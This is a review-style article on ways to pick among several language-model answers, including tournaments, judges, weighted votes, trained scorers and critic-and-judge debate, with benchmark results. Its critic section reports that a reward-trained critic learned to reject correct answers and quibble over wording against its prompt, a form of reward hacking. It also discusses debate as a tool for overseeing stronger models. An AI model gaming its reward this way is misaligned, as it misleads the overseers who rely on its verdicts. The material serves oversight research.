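Equal scores give 0.5, and a narrow preference counts for less than a clear one. The scores differ by at most 1, so the result lies between 0.27 and 0.73.

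With N candidates and k pivots, the tournament needs at most N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. For 20 candidates and three pivots, the limit is 20 + 51 + 3 = 74, while comparing every pair would take 190. The tournament saves few comparisons when the pool is small. For example, if five candidates stand in the order A, B, C, D, E around a circle, the first step compares AB, BC, CD, DE and EA. If B and D become the pivots, only BD, BE and AD remain, so the total is eight comparisons instead of ten. If the two pivots are neighbours, the total is nine.

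Kwok and colleagues tested how accuracy changed with the number of comparisons, using 20 attempts at each Terminal-Bench task. V1 is an earlier pairwise method.

| Method | Total comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 0 | 52.6% |
| V1, smallest budget | 1,400 | 64.6% |
| Pivot tournament, 3 pivots | 4,723 | 66.2% |
| Pivot tournament, 9 pivots | 9,630 | 67.1% |
| Every pair | 13,111 | 67.4% |

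Most of the improvement came from the first 1,400 comparisons. The next 11,700 added less than three points.

In the main Terminal-Bench experiment, GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task and Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, chose among them. Accuracy rose from 83.1% for a single attempt to 86.5%. An oracle that always chose a correct attempt when one existed would have reached 92.1%. These percentages correspond to 74, 77 and 82 of the 89 tasks, so the method solved three more tasks than a single attempt and missed five that it could have solved. Each comparison checked three criteria eight times each, for a total of 24 checks per comparison and roughly 200 per task.

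The gain was smaller on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. For each problem, the judge chose among three attempts, each from a different model. Its choices were right 78.2% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the best of the three models alone. A perfect judge would have scored 84.4%.

### Scoring first, then comparing the leaders

Zhao and colleagues combined pointwise and pairwise judging. Gemini 1.5 Pro checked each of its 200 answers up to 50 times. It compared the top three answers in pairs only if their scores were nearly equal but their results differed, and it repeated each comparison 100 times.

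The models date from September 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Each figure in the table is the number of correct answers in a single run. The last row is OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

| Method | AIME 2024 (15 questions) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Majority vote of 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
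| Repeated checks only | 7 | 457 | 125 | 94 |
| Checks, then comparisons | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| o1-preview, one answer | 7 | 428 | 131 | 95 |

In the AIME problem described earlier, the one response with the correct answer, 601, passed 49 of its 50 checks, while no response with the most common answer, 1, passed more than 18. The next-highest score was 38, for another wrong answer, 6, which appeared 11 times. The gap between 49 and 38 was wide enough to make head-to-head comparisons unnecessary.

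The checks used far more computation than the vote. On AIME, each check took about 13,000 tokens, so checking 200 answers 50 times each took about 130 million tokens per question, which cost about $650 at the prices of the time. Dropping weak candidates after ten checks cut this to about $200, and using the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash for the checks cut it to $12.

Zhao and colleagues concluded that comparing candidates helps a judge locate errors it might miss when reading a solution alone. If two solutions agree for three steps and differ at the fourth, at least one of them went wrong at the fourth. In the comparison prompt, they therefore told the judge to find each point where the solutions diverged and decide which was right there.

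Comparisons helped most when the checks were too lenient. On MATH, the three leading candidates had an average score of nearly 0.90, and the checks alone totaled 457, compared with 460 for the vote. Adding comparisons raised the total to 467.

However, a judge has to be capable enough to use the differences. Zhao and colleagues built a small test from hard cases left over from their experiments. o1-preview rejected 68.8% of wrong solutions when shown them one at a time, and it picked the correct solution from a pair 84.5% of the time. GPT-4o rejected 31.0% and picked correctly in 43.2% of the comparisons, which is worse than guessing.

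Zhao and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy rose as the pool of candidates grew, even though a larger pool contains more wrong answers that could fool the judge. They looked only at questions that had at least one correct candidate and that voting did not already answer correctly. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution that is also clearly written, which makes it easier to verify.

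Giving a judge more candidates does not always make its selections more accurate. When Ma and colleagues increased the number of candidates passed to a small trained judge from 8 to 16 on GSM8K, the accuracy of the selected answers fell from 36.3% to 33.0%, even though the oracle ceiling (the accuracy of a judge that always picks a correct candidate when there is one) rose from 63.9% to 82.5%.

### The form in which candidates reach the judge

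Zhao and colleagues' second lesson is that the best form for writing a solution may not be the best form for checking it. Models solve problems more reliably when they reason step by step, but the resulting text can be loose and hard to verify. Zhao and colleagues therefore began each check by having the solution rewritten as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, and only then had it searched for errors.

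Rewriting modestly improved the judge's measured accuracy. On MATH, the judge rejected 14% of correct solutions and accepted 17% of incorrect ones with rewriting, compared with 16% and 18% without it. On AIME problems, both error rates were 7% with rewriting, compared with 11% and 12% without it, but that test covered only six questions. Checking the parts of a solution in separate calls made the judge less accurate, with error rates of 19% and 23% on MATH.

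Sometimes the form of a candidate prevents the system from selecting it at all. Ma and colleagues define *selectable coverage* as the share of questions whose pool contains a correct candidate that also meets three conditions: software can read its final answer, the answer has the required form (such as an option letter), and the text is free of leftover instructions and similar clutter. The ordinary oracle ceiling requires only a readable correct answer. They also split final accuracy into two parts:

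accuracy = oracle ceiling × share of those questions on which the selector chooses a correct candidate.

On GSM8K, for example, the ceiling was 48.8% and the selector succeeded on 58.9% of those questions, which gives an accuracy of 28.7%.

Ma and colleagues repaired the candidates before selection. Their system completed unfinished solutions, put answers into the required form, and removed clutter and duplicates. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each, the number answered correctly rose from 11 to 38. That is still only 19%, while guessing would get about 25%. The generator was a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and its replies were limited to 128 tokens, so many stopped before reaching an answer. A larger model with a higher token limit would have fewer such failures to repair.

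Repairs can also add correct candidates without improving the final choice. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the share of questions with at least one correct candidate rose from 40.7% to 47.7%, but accuracy fell from 23.6% to 22.8%. Results for majority voting on the same pools help explain why. The repairs gave 1,620 questions their first correct candidate, but the vote chose it on only 261. On questions that had a correct candidate both before and after the repairs, the vote's success rate fell from 57.3% to 47.7%.

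The size of the benefit depended on the selector. On the same stored GPQA pools, the repairs raised a 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 6.6% to 23.2%, but raised majority voting's only from 16.7% to 19.7%, a gain that could be due to chance. Formatting the candidates differently can therefore change whether the judge or the vote is more accurate. The repairs also generated up to four additional completions per question, so they changed the pool's content as well as its presentation.

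In a separate experiment to isolate the effect of presentation, Ma and colleagues changed only the words that introduced the final answer, for example from "Final answer: C" to "Option C". This altered the judge's selection on 9.9% of the 381 eligible questions. Overall accuracy barely changed, because the new selections helped about as often as they hurt.

The simplest remedy may be to control the format when the generator writes its answer. In a new run on GPQA, selection was right 17.2% of the time with unrepaired candidates and 23.2% with repaired ones. Accuracy was 29.8% with constrained decoding, which restricts the tokens a model can produce so that its output follows a required format. Adding the repairs to constrained decoding did not improve accuracy further (28.8%).

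## When a judge beats majority voting

Majority voting picks the generator's most common answer, whether or not it is right. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) therefore calls it a "mode amplifier", the mode being the most common value. When that answer is wrong, more votes cannot help, but a judge might.

### Why voting levels off

The vote can level off early. In Bay and Yearick's stored replies, it was close to its 45% limit after 64 replies, while the oracle ceiling kept rising to 88% at 256. Most of the later replies repeated earlier answers. On the easier GSM8K problems, with 10,000 replies each, the vote of Llama-3-8B-Instruct levelled off at 87%, although every problem had at least one correct reply. On the harder MATH problems, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) puts the same model's vote near 43% and its ceiling at 98%.

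*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compares small models' single replies with majority votes over 64 replies, and reports that voting lowered accuracy on most of the hard science questions tested. Two low-compute rules for deciding in advance which questions to vote on did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

A judge can improve on the vote only where a correct answer is present but outnumbered. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) classifies 2,000 cases from five sets of stored replies by their outcome after twelve replies. The vote was right in 819 cases. In 516 a correct answer was present but not selected, and in the other 665 no reply was correct. A judge could therefore have corrected up to 516 wrong choices and replaced up to 819 right ones with wrong answers. If it corrected 40% of the 516 and got 10% of the 819 wrong, accuracy would rise by about six percentage points. If it got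 25% of the 819 wrong, the gain would disappear.

### Weighting votes by a judge's ranking

Ji and colleagues measured this trade-off on the 81,390 stored pools described earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight Chinese model, generated the candidates. About three-quarters of the 16,278 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Pro, and the rest from GPQA, MedXpertQA (medicine), MuSR (stories that require several steps of reasoning) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level academic questions).

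The same model acted as judge in a separate call. It received the question, the answer options and the eight explanations in random order, but not the answers the candidates had chosen or any vote counts. It then ranked the explanations from best to worst.

| Selection rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 63.8% |
| Judge's first choice | 69.0% |
| Votes weighted by the judge's ranking | about 70.9% |

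The weighted vote gives each candidate a weight of

w = (k − i)ᵗ,

where k is the number of candidates, i is the candidate's place in the ranking, counted from 0, and t controls how much the ranking matters. The answer with the largest total weight wins. With k = 8 and t = 2, the weights from first place to last are 64, 49, 36, 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1.

Suppose that the judge ranks two correct candidates first and second, that five candidates with the same wrong answer take places three to seven, and that a different wrong answer comes last. The vote is 5 to 2 for the wrong answer. With t = 2, the correct answer wins by 113 to 90:

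| t | Correct answer, ranked 1st and 2nd | Wrong answer, ranked 3rd to 7th | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 5 × 1 = 5 | Wrong |
| 1 | 8 + 7 = 15 | 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 20 | Wrong |
| 2 | 64 + 49 = 113 | 36 + 25 + 16 + 9 + 4 = 90 | Correct |
| 5 | 49,575 | 12,200 | Correct |

Setting t to 0 gives an ordinary vote. At t = 5, the top candidate's weight of 32,768 exceeds the combined weight of the other seven (29,008), so the rule always follows the judge's first choice.

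Intermediate values of t can also correct the judge. If the judge ranks a lone incorrect answer first and correct candidates second and third, the correct answer still wins by 85 to 64 when t = 2. This helps explain why the weighted vote beat the judge's first choice by almost two points.

Accuracy stayed between 70.8% and 70.95% for t = 2, 3 and 4. Ji and colleagues identified this range of t after seeing the results, but the choice within it hardly affects overall accuracy. The best setting varied between benchmarks and between pairs of models, so a new system would need its own test.

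### Where the judge gains and where it loses

The judge's first choice beat the vote on all five benchmarks, by between 4.3 points on MMLU-Pro and 10.6 on MuSR. The benefit depended on how often the generator got a question right:

| Share of the generator's replies that were correct | Questions | Judge's first choice compared with the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 and below 12.5% | 2,407 | +6.0 points |
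| 12.5% to 62.5% | 10,269 | +7.9 points |
| Above 62.5% and below 100% | about 3,200 | −3.2 points |

In the last group, the vote was already highly reliable, so there were many correct results the judge could overturn and few wrong ones it could correct. Using the judge only where it helps would require identifying each question's group, but a pool with seven matching answers looks the same whether those answers are right or wrong.

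On the questions with the fewest correct replies, the judge ranked candidates worse than chance, with a rank AUC below 0.5. The small number of correct candidates the judge saw doesn't fully explain this. In a control on 12,184 questions, Ji and colleagues always showed the judge two correct and six wrong candidates, and its rankings were still less reliable on questions the generator rarely got right.

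They attribute this to correct and incorrect explanations being harder to tell apart on these questions. If the generator nearly always makes the same mistake, it is probably a tempting one and may convince a judge too. When a different model, Mimo v2.5, ranked the same candidates, its reliability also rose steeply with the share of correct replies, so the effect was not just due to DeepSeek judging its own work.

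Flawed labels could add to the effect. Some of the rare candidates labeled correct may be lucky guesses with poor explanations, which a good judge should rank low. Some answer keys may also be wrong.

Even so, the judge gained six points over the vote in the group with the fewest correct candidates. When one candidate in eight is correct, a random choice is correct 12.5% of the time, while a vote can select the correct answer only if the other seven all differ from one another, and then only through a lucky tie-break. So a judge that ranks candidates poorly can still beat the vote.

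Another experiment suggests what the judge was doing. On 713 pools in which correct candidates were outnumbered, Ji and colleagues varied what the judge could see:

| What the judge saw | Rank AUC |
|---|---|
| Answers and explanations | 0.684 |
| Explanations only | 0.655 |
| Answers only | 0.654 |
| Answers attached to the wrong explanations | 0.568 |
| Explanations attached to the wrong answers | 0.482 |

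When the judge sees only a list of answers, it has no reasoning to check, so it has to work on the question itself to rank them. It did almost as well this way as when it also saw the explanations, so much of its advantage on these pools may have come from solving the question again rather than from finding faults in the candidates' reasoning.

### Larger pools and the cost of judging

The judge's advantage over majority voting shrank as the number of candidates grew. On up to 11,241 questions, its first choice beat the vote by 13.5 points with two candidates. With fourteen, it led by 0.75 points, which could be due to chance, and with sixteen it trailed by 0.3 points.

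The gain is large at two candidates partly because a two-way vote is, on average, no more accurate than a single reply. The candidates either agree, or they tie and the system picks one at random. In larger pools, correct answers can accumulate and win the vote without a judge.

The judge and the vote tied at sixteen because two effects cancelled out. The judge beat the vote by 20.8 points in pools where less than a quarter of the candidates were correct, and lost by 8.2 points where a quarter or more were correct.

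*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) seems at first to contradict this. It reports that pairwise judging recovered a nearly constant share of the possible gain as the pool grew, on a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems called GSM-Plus. The difference lies largely in the starting point:

| Candidates | Vote | Pairwise judge | Oracle ceiling | Share recovered, from a single answer | Share recovered, from the vote |
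|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.6% | 60.2% | 63.6% | 77% | 76% |
| 4 | 59.7% | 69.7% | 75.0% | 80% | 65% |

The judge's share holds steady when measured from the score of a single answer (49.1%), but falls when measured from the vote's score, because the vote has improved. With four candidates, the judge was still ten points ahead of the vote, so its advantage lasted better here than you would expect from the share alone.

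Ji and colleagues also estimated the cost of the extra accuracy. Adding the judge to pools of two to six candidates cost between $0.10 and $0.39 per 1,000 additional correct answers. With fourteen candidates it cost $6.28 per 1,000, which is still less than a cent per answer. With sixteen, adding the judge produced no additional correct answers.

Ji and colleagues calculated these estimates from the length of the stored prompts and replies, which appears to leave out the models' internal reasoning, often a large part of the cost. They also compared the judge with a vote on the same pool, not with a vote on a larger pool that cost as much as the smaller pool and its judge together.

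### How the candidates were written

The answers in the stored pools were unusually varied. Ji and colleagues encouraged this by telling the generator to consider one particular answer option, changing the option from sample to sample. The generator could still choose another answer, but a single reply from these pools was right only 42.5% of the time.

DeepSeek's models normally do much better. The company's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives MMLU-Pro scores between 82.9% and 87.5% for the modes of V4-Flash and the larger V4-Pro. In Ji and colleagues' separate medical experiment, V4-Flash answered 39.9% of the MedXpertQA questions correctly on one attempt. Those two benchmarks supply 14,482 of the 16,278 questions. A model that scored 82.9% and 39.9% on them and got every other question wrong would still answer about 67% of the whole set correctly with one ordinary reply per question.

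That already exceeds the 63.8% scored by a vote over eight of the scattered candidates. The single reply would match the best weighted vote if it got only a third of the other 1,796 questions right. This estimate is rough, because DeepSeek's published scores may come from different prompts and settings. Even so, the seven-point gain only compares selection rules on these particular pools, and does not show that judging scattered candidates beats asking the question normally and taking a vote.

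Results from Mimo v2.5 support the same conclusion. With its internal reasoning off, a majority vote over sixteen candidates scored 20.3%, while DeepSeek's first choice from the same pools scored 57.7%. With reasoning on, the vote alone scored 61.8% on the same questions, and adding the judge raised that to 64.8%. Turning reasoning on therefore helped more than adding a judge to the weaker generator, although generating the candidates also took more computation.

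### More answers or more checks

Singhi and colleagues put the two uses of computation on the same scale. A model wrote S solutions to each problem and then checked each one V times, and they took the solution with the highest average check. If a check is λ times as long as a solution, the total cost is proportional to

C = S(1 + λV).

A vote has no checks, so its cost is simply S.

On MATH problems, Llama-3.1-8B generated solutions, and a version of it trained to write checks judged them. With 32 checks per solution, the judge matched the accuracy of majority voting using a quarter as many solutions. But when the checks were counted, it needed eight times as much computation as majority voting to reach that accuracy.

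| Generator and benchmark | Computation needed to match the vote | Computation for the larger gain | Gain over the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA | – | 256× | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

The first two generators had judges trained for the task, and the others had judges that used an ordinary prompt. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, needed the smallest increase. The MATH test set had 128 problems and the GPQA set had 64, so the 3.8% gain amounts to at most about five problems.

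Checking answers is a better use of compute than sampling more votes only at high compute budgets, because voting plateaus. Llama-3.1-8B's majority vote stopped improving at around 128 solutions. Until that point, the compute needed for checks would have been better used to sample more solutions. Beyond it, extra votes add almost nothing, so even an inefficient judge improves accuracy more. Checks helped most on hard problems, with relative improvements of up to 30% on the most difficult level of MATH.

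For systems that do use checks, Singhi and colleagues fitted the best division of the budget as

S ∝ C⁰·⁵⁷ and V ∝ C⁰·³⁹.

With ten times the budget, this means generating about 3.7 times as many solutions and running about 2.5 times as many checks on each. The exponents come from one model and benchmark, although experiments on other models also favoured adding solutions faster than checks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* disputes that any such rule holds generally, because the best split between solutions and checks in its experiments changed with the budget, the models and the judge.

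A newer comparison, *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), was inconclusive. It tests a system that checks the steps of an answer and then either certifies it or declines. On GPQA, with the stronger of two checkers, the system certified 35% of the answers, and 87.6% of those were right, compared with 56.3% of all the initial answers. Majority voting can also decline to answer when too few replies agree. The paper compared the system with an eight-reply vote that used about the same number of output tokens and answered the same share of questions. The data established neither that the checker was better nor that the two were equivalent.

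### Cheap trained scorers combined with votes

Most of the cost of checking comes from writing out the check. Montgomery and colleagues avoided it with a small scorer, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reads a solution once and produces a single number. They trained it on solutions from ten models, keeping only problems for which some solutions were right and others wrong. For each pair of one correct and one incorrect solution, the training penalty was

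−log σ(r₁ − r₂), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

where r₁ is the correct solution's score and r₂ the incorrect one's. The penalty shrinks as the correct solution pulls ahead.

The scorer was not accurate enough to replace the vote, so they combined the two in two ways. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same answer. *Pessimistic verification* takes their average score and subtracts a penalty for having few of them:

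average score − α ln N / (n + 1),

where n is the number of solutions with that answer, N is the size of the pool, and α is 0.5 in their experiments. The rules can disagree, as in this invented pool of 32 solutions:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of solutions | 22 | 9 | 1 |
| Average score | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Total score, for weighted voting | 13.2 | 7.65 | 0.95 |
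| Average minus penalty | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.08 |

Majority voting and weighted voting choose A, best-of-N chooses C, and pessimistic verification chooses B. A lone solution with a high score wins only under best-of-N.

Montgomery and colleagues tested the rules on 32 solutions per problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model from early 2025:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
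|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-N | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted voting | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

Choosing the highest-scoring solution did worse than voting on all three mathematics sets, but both combinations beat voting on every set. Scoring added only 2% to the computation, less than generating one more solution would have, so the methods used nearly the same amount of computation.

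The gains are small, though. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so two and a half points is less than one problem. The reported margins of error, about half a point, come from redrawing solutions to the same problems and don't show how the methods would compare on new ones. The GPQA result is perhaps the most encouraging, because the scorer was trained only on mathematics.

Montgomery and colleagues also compared their scorer with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter model that writes out its checks. In about 14 minutes on one graphics processor, a system using Heimdall could write two solutions and check each twice, while one using the small scorer could write and score about sixteen. With that much time, the system using the scorer was up to 15.3 points more accurate. It stayed ahead until about 22 minutes, after which more solutions added little and the written checks became worth the extra time.

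*Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) attributes the advantage of such combinations to their vote, which still lets scattered wrong answers cancel out, whereas a rule that picks a single reply does not.

Weighting votes helps only if the weights help predict which answers are correct, and a model's own confidence often does little to predict this. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested 280 combinations of confidence-weighting method, benchmark and model, and none reliably beat a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes agreed 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases.

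In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) had more success without a judge or a trained scorer. They split 128 replies from Qwen3-1.7B into 16 groups of eight. A group whose replies agreed kept most of its vote, while a divided group passed much of its vote to groups with similar reasoning. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 40.7% to 42.2%. The baseline took one answer from each group and held a vote among the 16, counting ties as wrong. A direct vote over all 128 replies would have kept information that this baseline discarded, so it might have narrowed the gap.

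### Stronger generators

Better generators leave fewer voting errors that a judge can correct. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave 150 recent competition problems to three open reasoning models. A majority vote over 16 replies was right 78.4% of the time, and the oracle ceiling was 87.7%. Only 43% of the wrong votes came from pools that contained a correct answer. The figure was about 78% for the small Llama model that Bay and Yearick examined, although those pools were sixteen times as large.

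Ma and Zhang gained only 0.1 points over majority voting by having each generator judge its own answers. Each generator checked its five most common answers four times, and they replaced the most common answer only if every check rejected it and every check accepted one alternative. When a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, chose among the weakest generator's answers, accuracy rose by 4.9 points on the test problems but fell by 1.1 points on the development problems.

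If the judge is stronger than the generator, it could also answer the question itself. Ma and Zhang tested a version of this, in which eight replies from a second model replaced the first model's vote when at least five agreed on a different answer:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, vote over 16 | 69.6% |
| The same, with eight replies from Qwen3-30B able to replace the vote | 83.6% |
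| Qwen3-30B alone, vote over 8 | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-30B alone, vote over 16 | 84.2% |

The combination gained 14 points over the first row. But the same eight replies from Qwen3-30B did as well on their own, so the weaker model's 16 replies used extra compute without improving accuracy. Across all six pairings of the three models, no combination showed a clear advantage over the stronger model alone. These second models wrote fresh solutions rather than judging the candidates, but the same control applies to a judge.

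*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) applies that control to judges of answers about videos. When the vote had reached the oracle ceiling, judging did not help and sometimes made results significantly worse. In other cases, the judge was more accurate and cheaper to run when it answered the question without reading the candidates. Judging was worthwhile only when the vote was below the ceiling and the judge was both clearly stronger than the generator and from a different model family.

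Strong reasoning models may also make wrong answers harder to outvote. Althoubi compared the same models with reasoning on and off and found, in all ten comparisons, that two wrong answers to a question were more likely to match with reasoning on. The remaining errors then look more like a consensus, and a correct answer in the minority needs more votes to win.

On very hard puzzles, a judge can find a correct answer that only a minority of candidates gave. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system for ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Judges that read the candidates' full reasoning solved a net seven more puzzles than a majority vote, all with correct answers that the vote had not selected. On one puzzle, the judges selected the only correct candidate, although twelve others agreed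 on one wrong answer and eight on another. This is easier than choosing a single answer because the benchmark accepts two guesses per puzzle, so a judge can choose a minority answer and still keep the popular one.

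## Adding a separately prompted critic

Ji and colleagues' results suggested that a judge may rank candidates mostly by solving the question again instead of looking for faults in them. Adding a critic makes fault-finding a separate step. One model call writes an answer, a second looks for errors in it, and a third reads the answer and the critique and gives a verdict.

### What the critic and the judge read

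The critic usually reads the question and one answer. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, it first commits to agreeing or disagreeing with the answer, then gives its reasons, and cannot change sides later. On coding tasks, the prompt describes the exercise as a collaborative review and warns the critic that it loses if it rejects a program that the judge finds correct. In 2026 experiments by Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a way to oversee AI systems, the critic must instead argue that the answer is wrong, name one to three flaws, and never concede.

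A critic that is free to agree gives the judge useful evidence whether it agrees or objects. If the critic is told always to object, the objection itself carries no information, and the judge has to tell real faults from invented ones. Arcadia Alignment also turned off its critic's hidden reasoning to save money, so the critic often listed several flaws and withdrew them before it reached a real one. The researchers suspect that the judge had reason to distrust the critic by then.

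*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, summarizes its method as answer, critique, judge. A reader objected that a critic free to agree makes this a "scaffolded grader" and not a debate, and the reply accepted that the format is not adversarial. The distinction matters little to someone who only wants the right answer, but it matters more in training, where the reward can override the prompt. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the critic earned 1 − r, where r is the generator's reward. Early in training it often conceded that an answer was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. It had learned to attack skipped steps and to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

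The judge receives the question, the answer, the critique and sometimes a defence by the generator. In Elasky and colleagues' coding tasks, the prompt allowed the judge to reject a program only with a specific input on which it fails, traced through to the wrong output. To accept a program, the judge had to confirm that it handles at least one non-trivial example.

A critic can also read the whole pool at once. Criticizing eight answers separately takes eight critic calls and eight judge calls, while a pool critic needs one long call. It can find where the candidates differ, but seeing which answer most of them share may bias it towards that answer. In Morandi's RTLC system, described earlier, the critic lists the strengths and weaknesses of ten candidates and then gives the final answer itself, so there is no separate judge.

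### OpenAI's critic of 2024

The best-known early critic was built to help people rather than models. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and described each one. They then rated critiques of the altered programs, and the researchers trained the critic on those ratings. The inserted bugs gave the raters something definite to look for, and the raters agreed with one another more often on these critiques than on critiques of unaltered code.

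CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone, although the contractors could run the code and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. On code containing ChatGPT's own errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug and more likely to include a false one. To control this balance, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 critiques of each program and kept the one with the highest value of

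quality score + b × number of passages criticized,

where a separate model supplied the quality score. A larger b gives longer critiques, which miss less and invent more. People who started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them did better than either side alone: their critiques were about as thorough as the model's, with fewer invented bugs.

Unlike in these tests, people in an experiment by McAleese and colleagues had to choose between answers. The researchers sampled ChatGPT many times on hard competition problems until they had pairs of programs, one that passed the problem's tests and one that did not. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working program without running either, and could read a critique of each. The critiques did not significantly improve their accuracy.

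The researchers suspect that the cause is unequal effort, since ChatGPT needed many attempts to produce one working program, while the critic had only one attempt to find what was wrong with the incorrect one. Wrong candidates on hard problems also differ from programs with planted bugs, because they contain the mistakes that the model tends to make. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result is weak evidence about today's critics, but it shows that a critic can be good at finding bugs without helping to choose among candidates.

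### When a critique improves a judge's verdict

Two years later, the evidence is more favourable but still mixed. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that judges did no better with debates than with the answers alone. In May, Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on harder or cleaner tasks: 976 competitive-programming problems and the 120 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. In each pair, the stronger model generated the answer and, in a separate role, criticized it. The weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the baseline, called one-sided defence, the judge received only the generator's arguments for its own answer.

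| Generator and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | False endorsements, one-sided defence | False endorsements, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 27.7% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 18.3% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 13.5% | 13.5% |
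| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 13.3% | 14.9% |

The critic helped in the first three pairs and made no detectable difference in the last two. The experiment could have missed a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points in those two pairs. The simpler judge prompt described earlier cut the gain for Qwen3.5-122B to about 7 points, so the three gains range from about 7 to 16 points depending on the prompt.

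Nearly all the improvement came from rejecting more wrong answers. The share of verdicts that rejected a correct answer changed by less than three percentage points in each of the three pairs. The table gives false endorsements as a share of all verdicts, which understates how often the judge accepted a wrong answer. Only about 26% of Qwen3.5-122B's programs were wrong, and its judge accepted roughly 60% of those after a one-sided defence and about a third with a critic.

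Macro-F1 can change just because a judge approves more or fewer answers. If half the answers are correct, a judge that guesses at random scores 0.50 when it approves half of them and about 0.40 when it approves 90%. But the improvement from adding a critic also appears in the plain error rates, which fell from 30.3% to 19.3% for the Claude pair, from 19.2% to 8.3% for Gemini and from 19.5% to 12.1% for Qwen3.5-122B.

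### The two conditions

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps only if it is better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checks what the critic says instead of repeating it. The next table covers a shorter format, in which the judge reads the answer and at most one critique. The accuracies are calculated from the study's error counts. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some of its own checking, such as tracing the code or working out a puzzle's rule.

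| Generator and critic | Judge alone | Critic alone | Judge with one critique | Judge checked, without critique | Judge checked, with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 78% | 80% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 91% | 91% | 78% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 78% | 89% | 89% | 94% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83% | 80% | 82% | 67% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 75% | 76% | 77% | 61% | 25% |

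In every pair, the judge with a critique was about as accurate as the critic by itself. The critique therefore improved the judge's accuracy by about 11 to 15 points when the critic was that much better than the judge, and by little or nothing when the critic was no better.

To help, a critic has to be better at checking answers than the particular judge it assists. Being better at checking answers than at producing them is not enough. The models used as critics here all solved 60% to 74% of the tasks and judged 76% to 91% of the answers correctly, yet two of them did not help their judges.

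This also raises the question of why a separate judge is needed. Someone who trusts the stronger model could simply use its own verdict and would lose almost nothing. The judge matters for oversight, where the point is to avoid taking the stronger model's word. If the aim is only to pick good answers, the obvious alternative is a better judge, and Elasky and colleagues tried that for one pair. They kept the answers and critiques from Qwen3.5-122B and made the same model the judge:

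| What the judge reads | Macro-F1, Qwen3.5-35B as judge | Macro-F1, Qwen3.5-122B as judge | Tokens per task, smaller judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 0.661 | 0.801 | 21,100 |
| The answer and speeches defending it | 0.692 | 0.805 | 38,000 |
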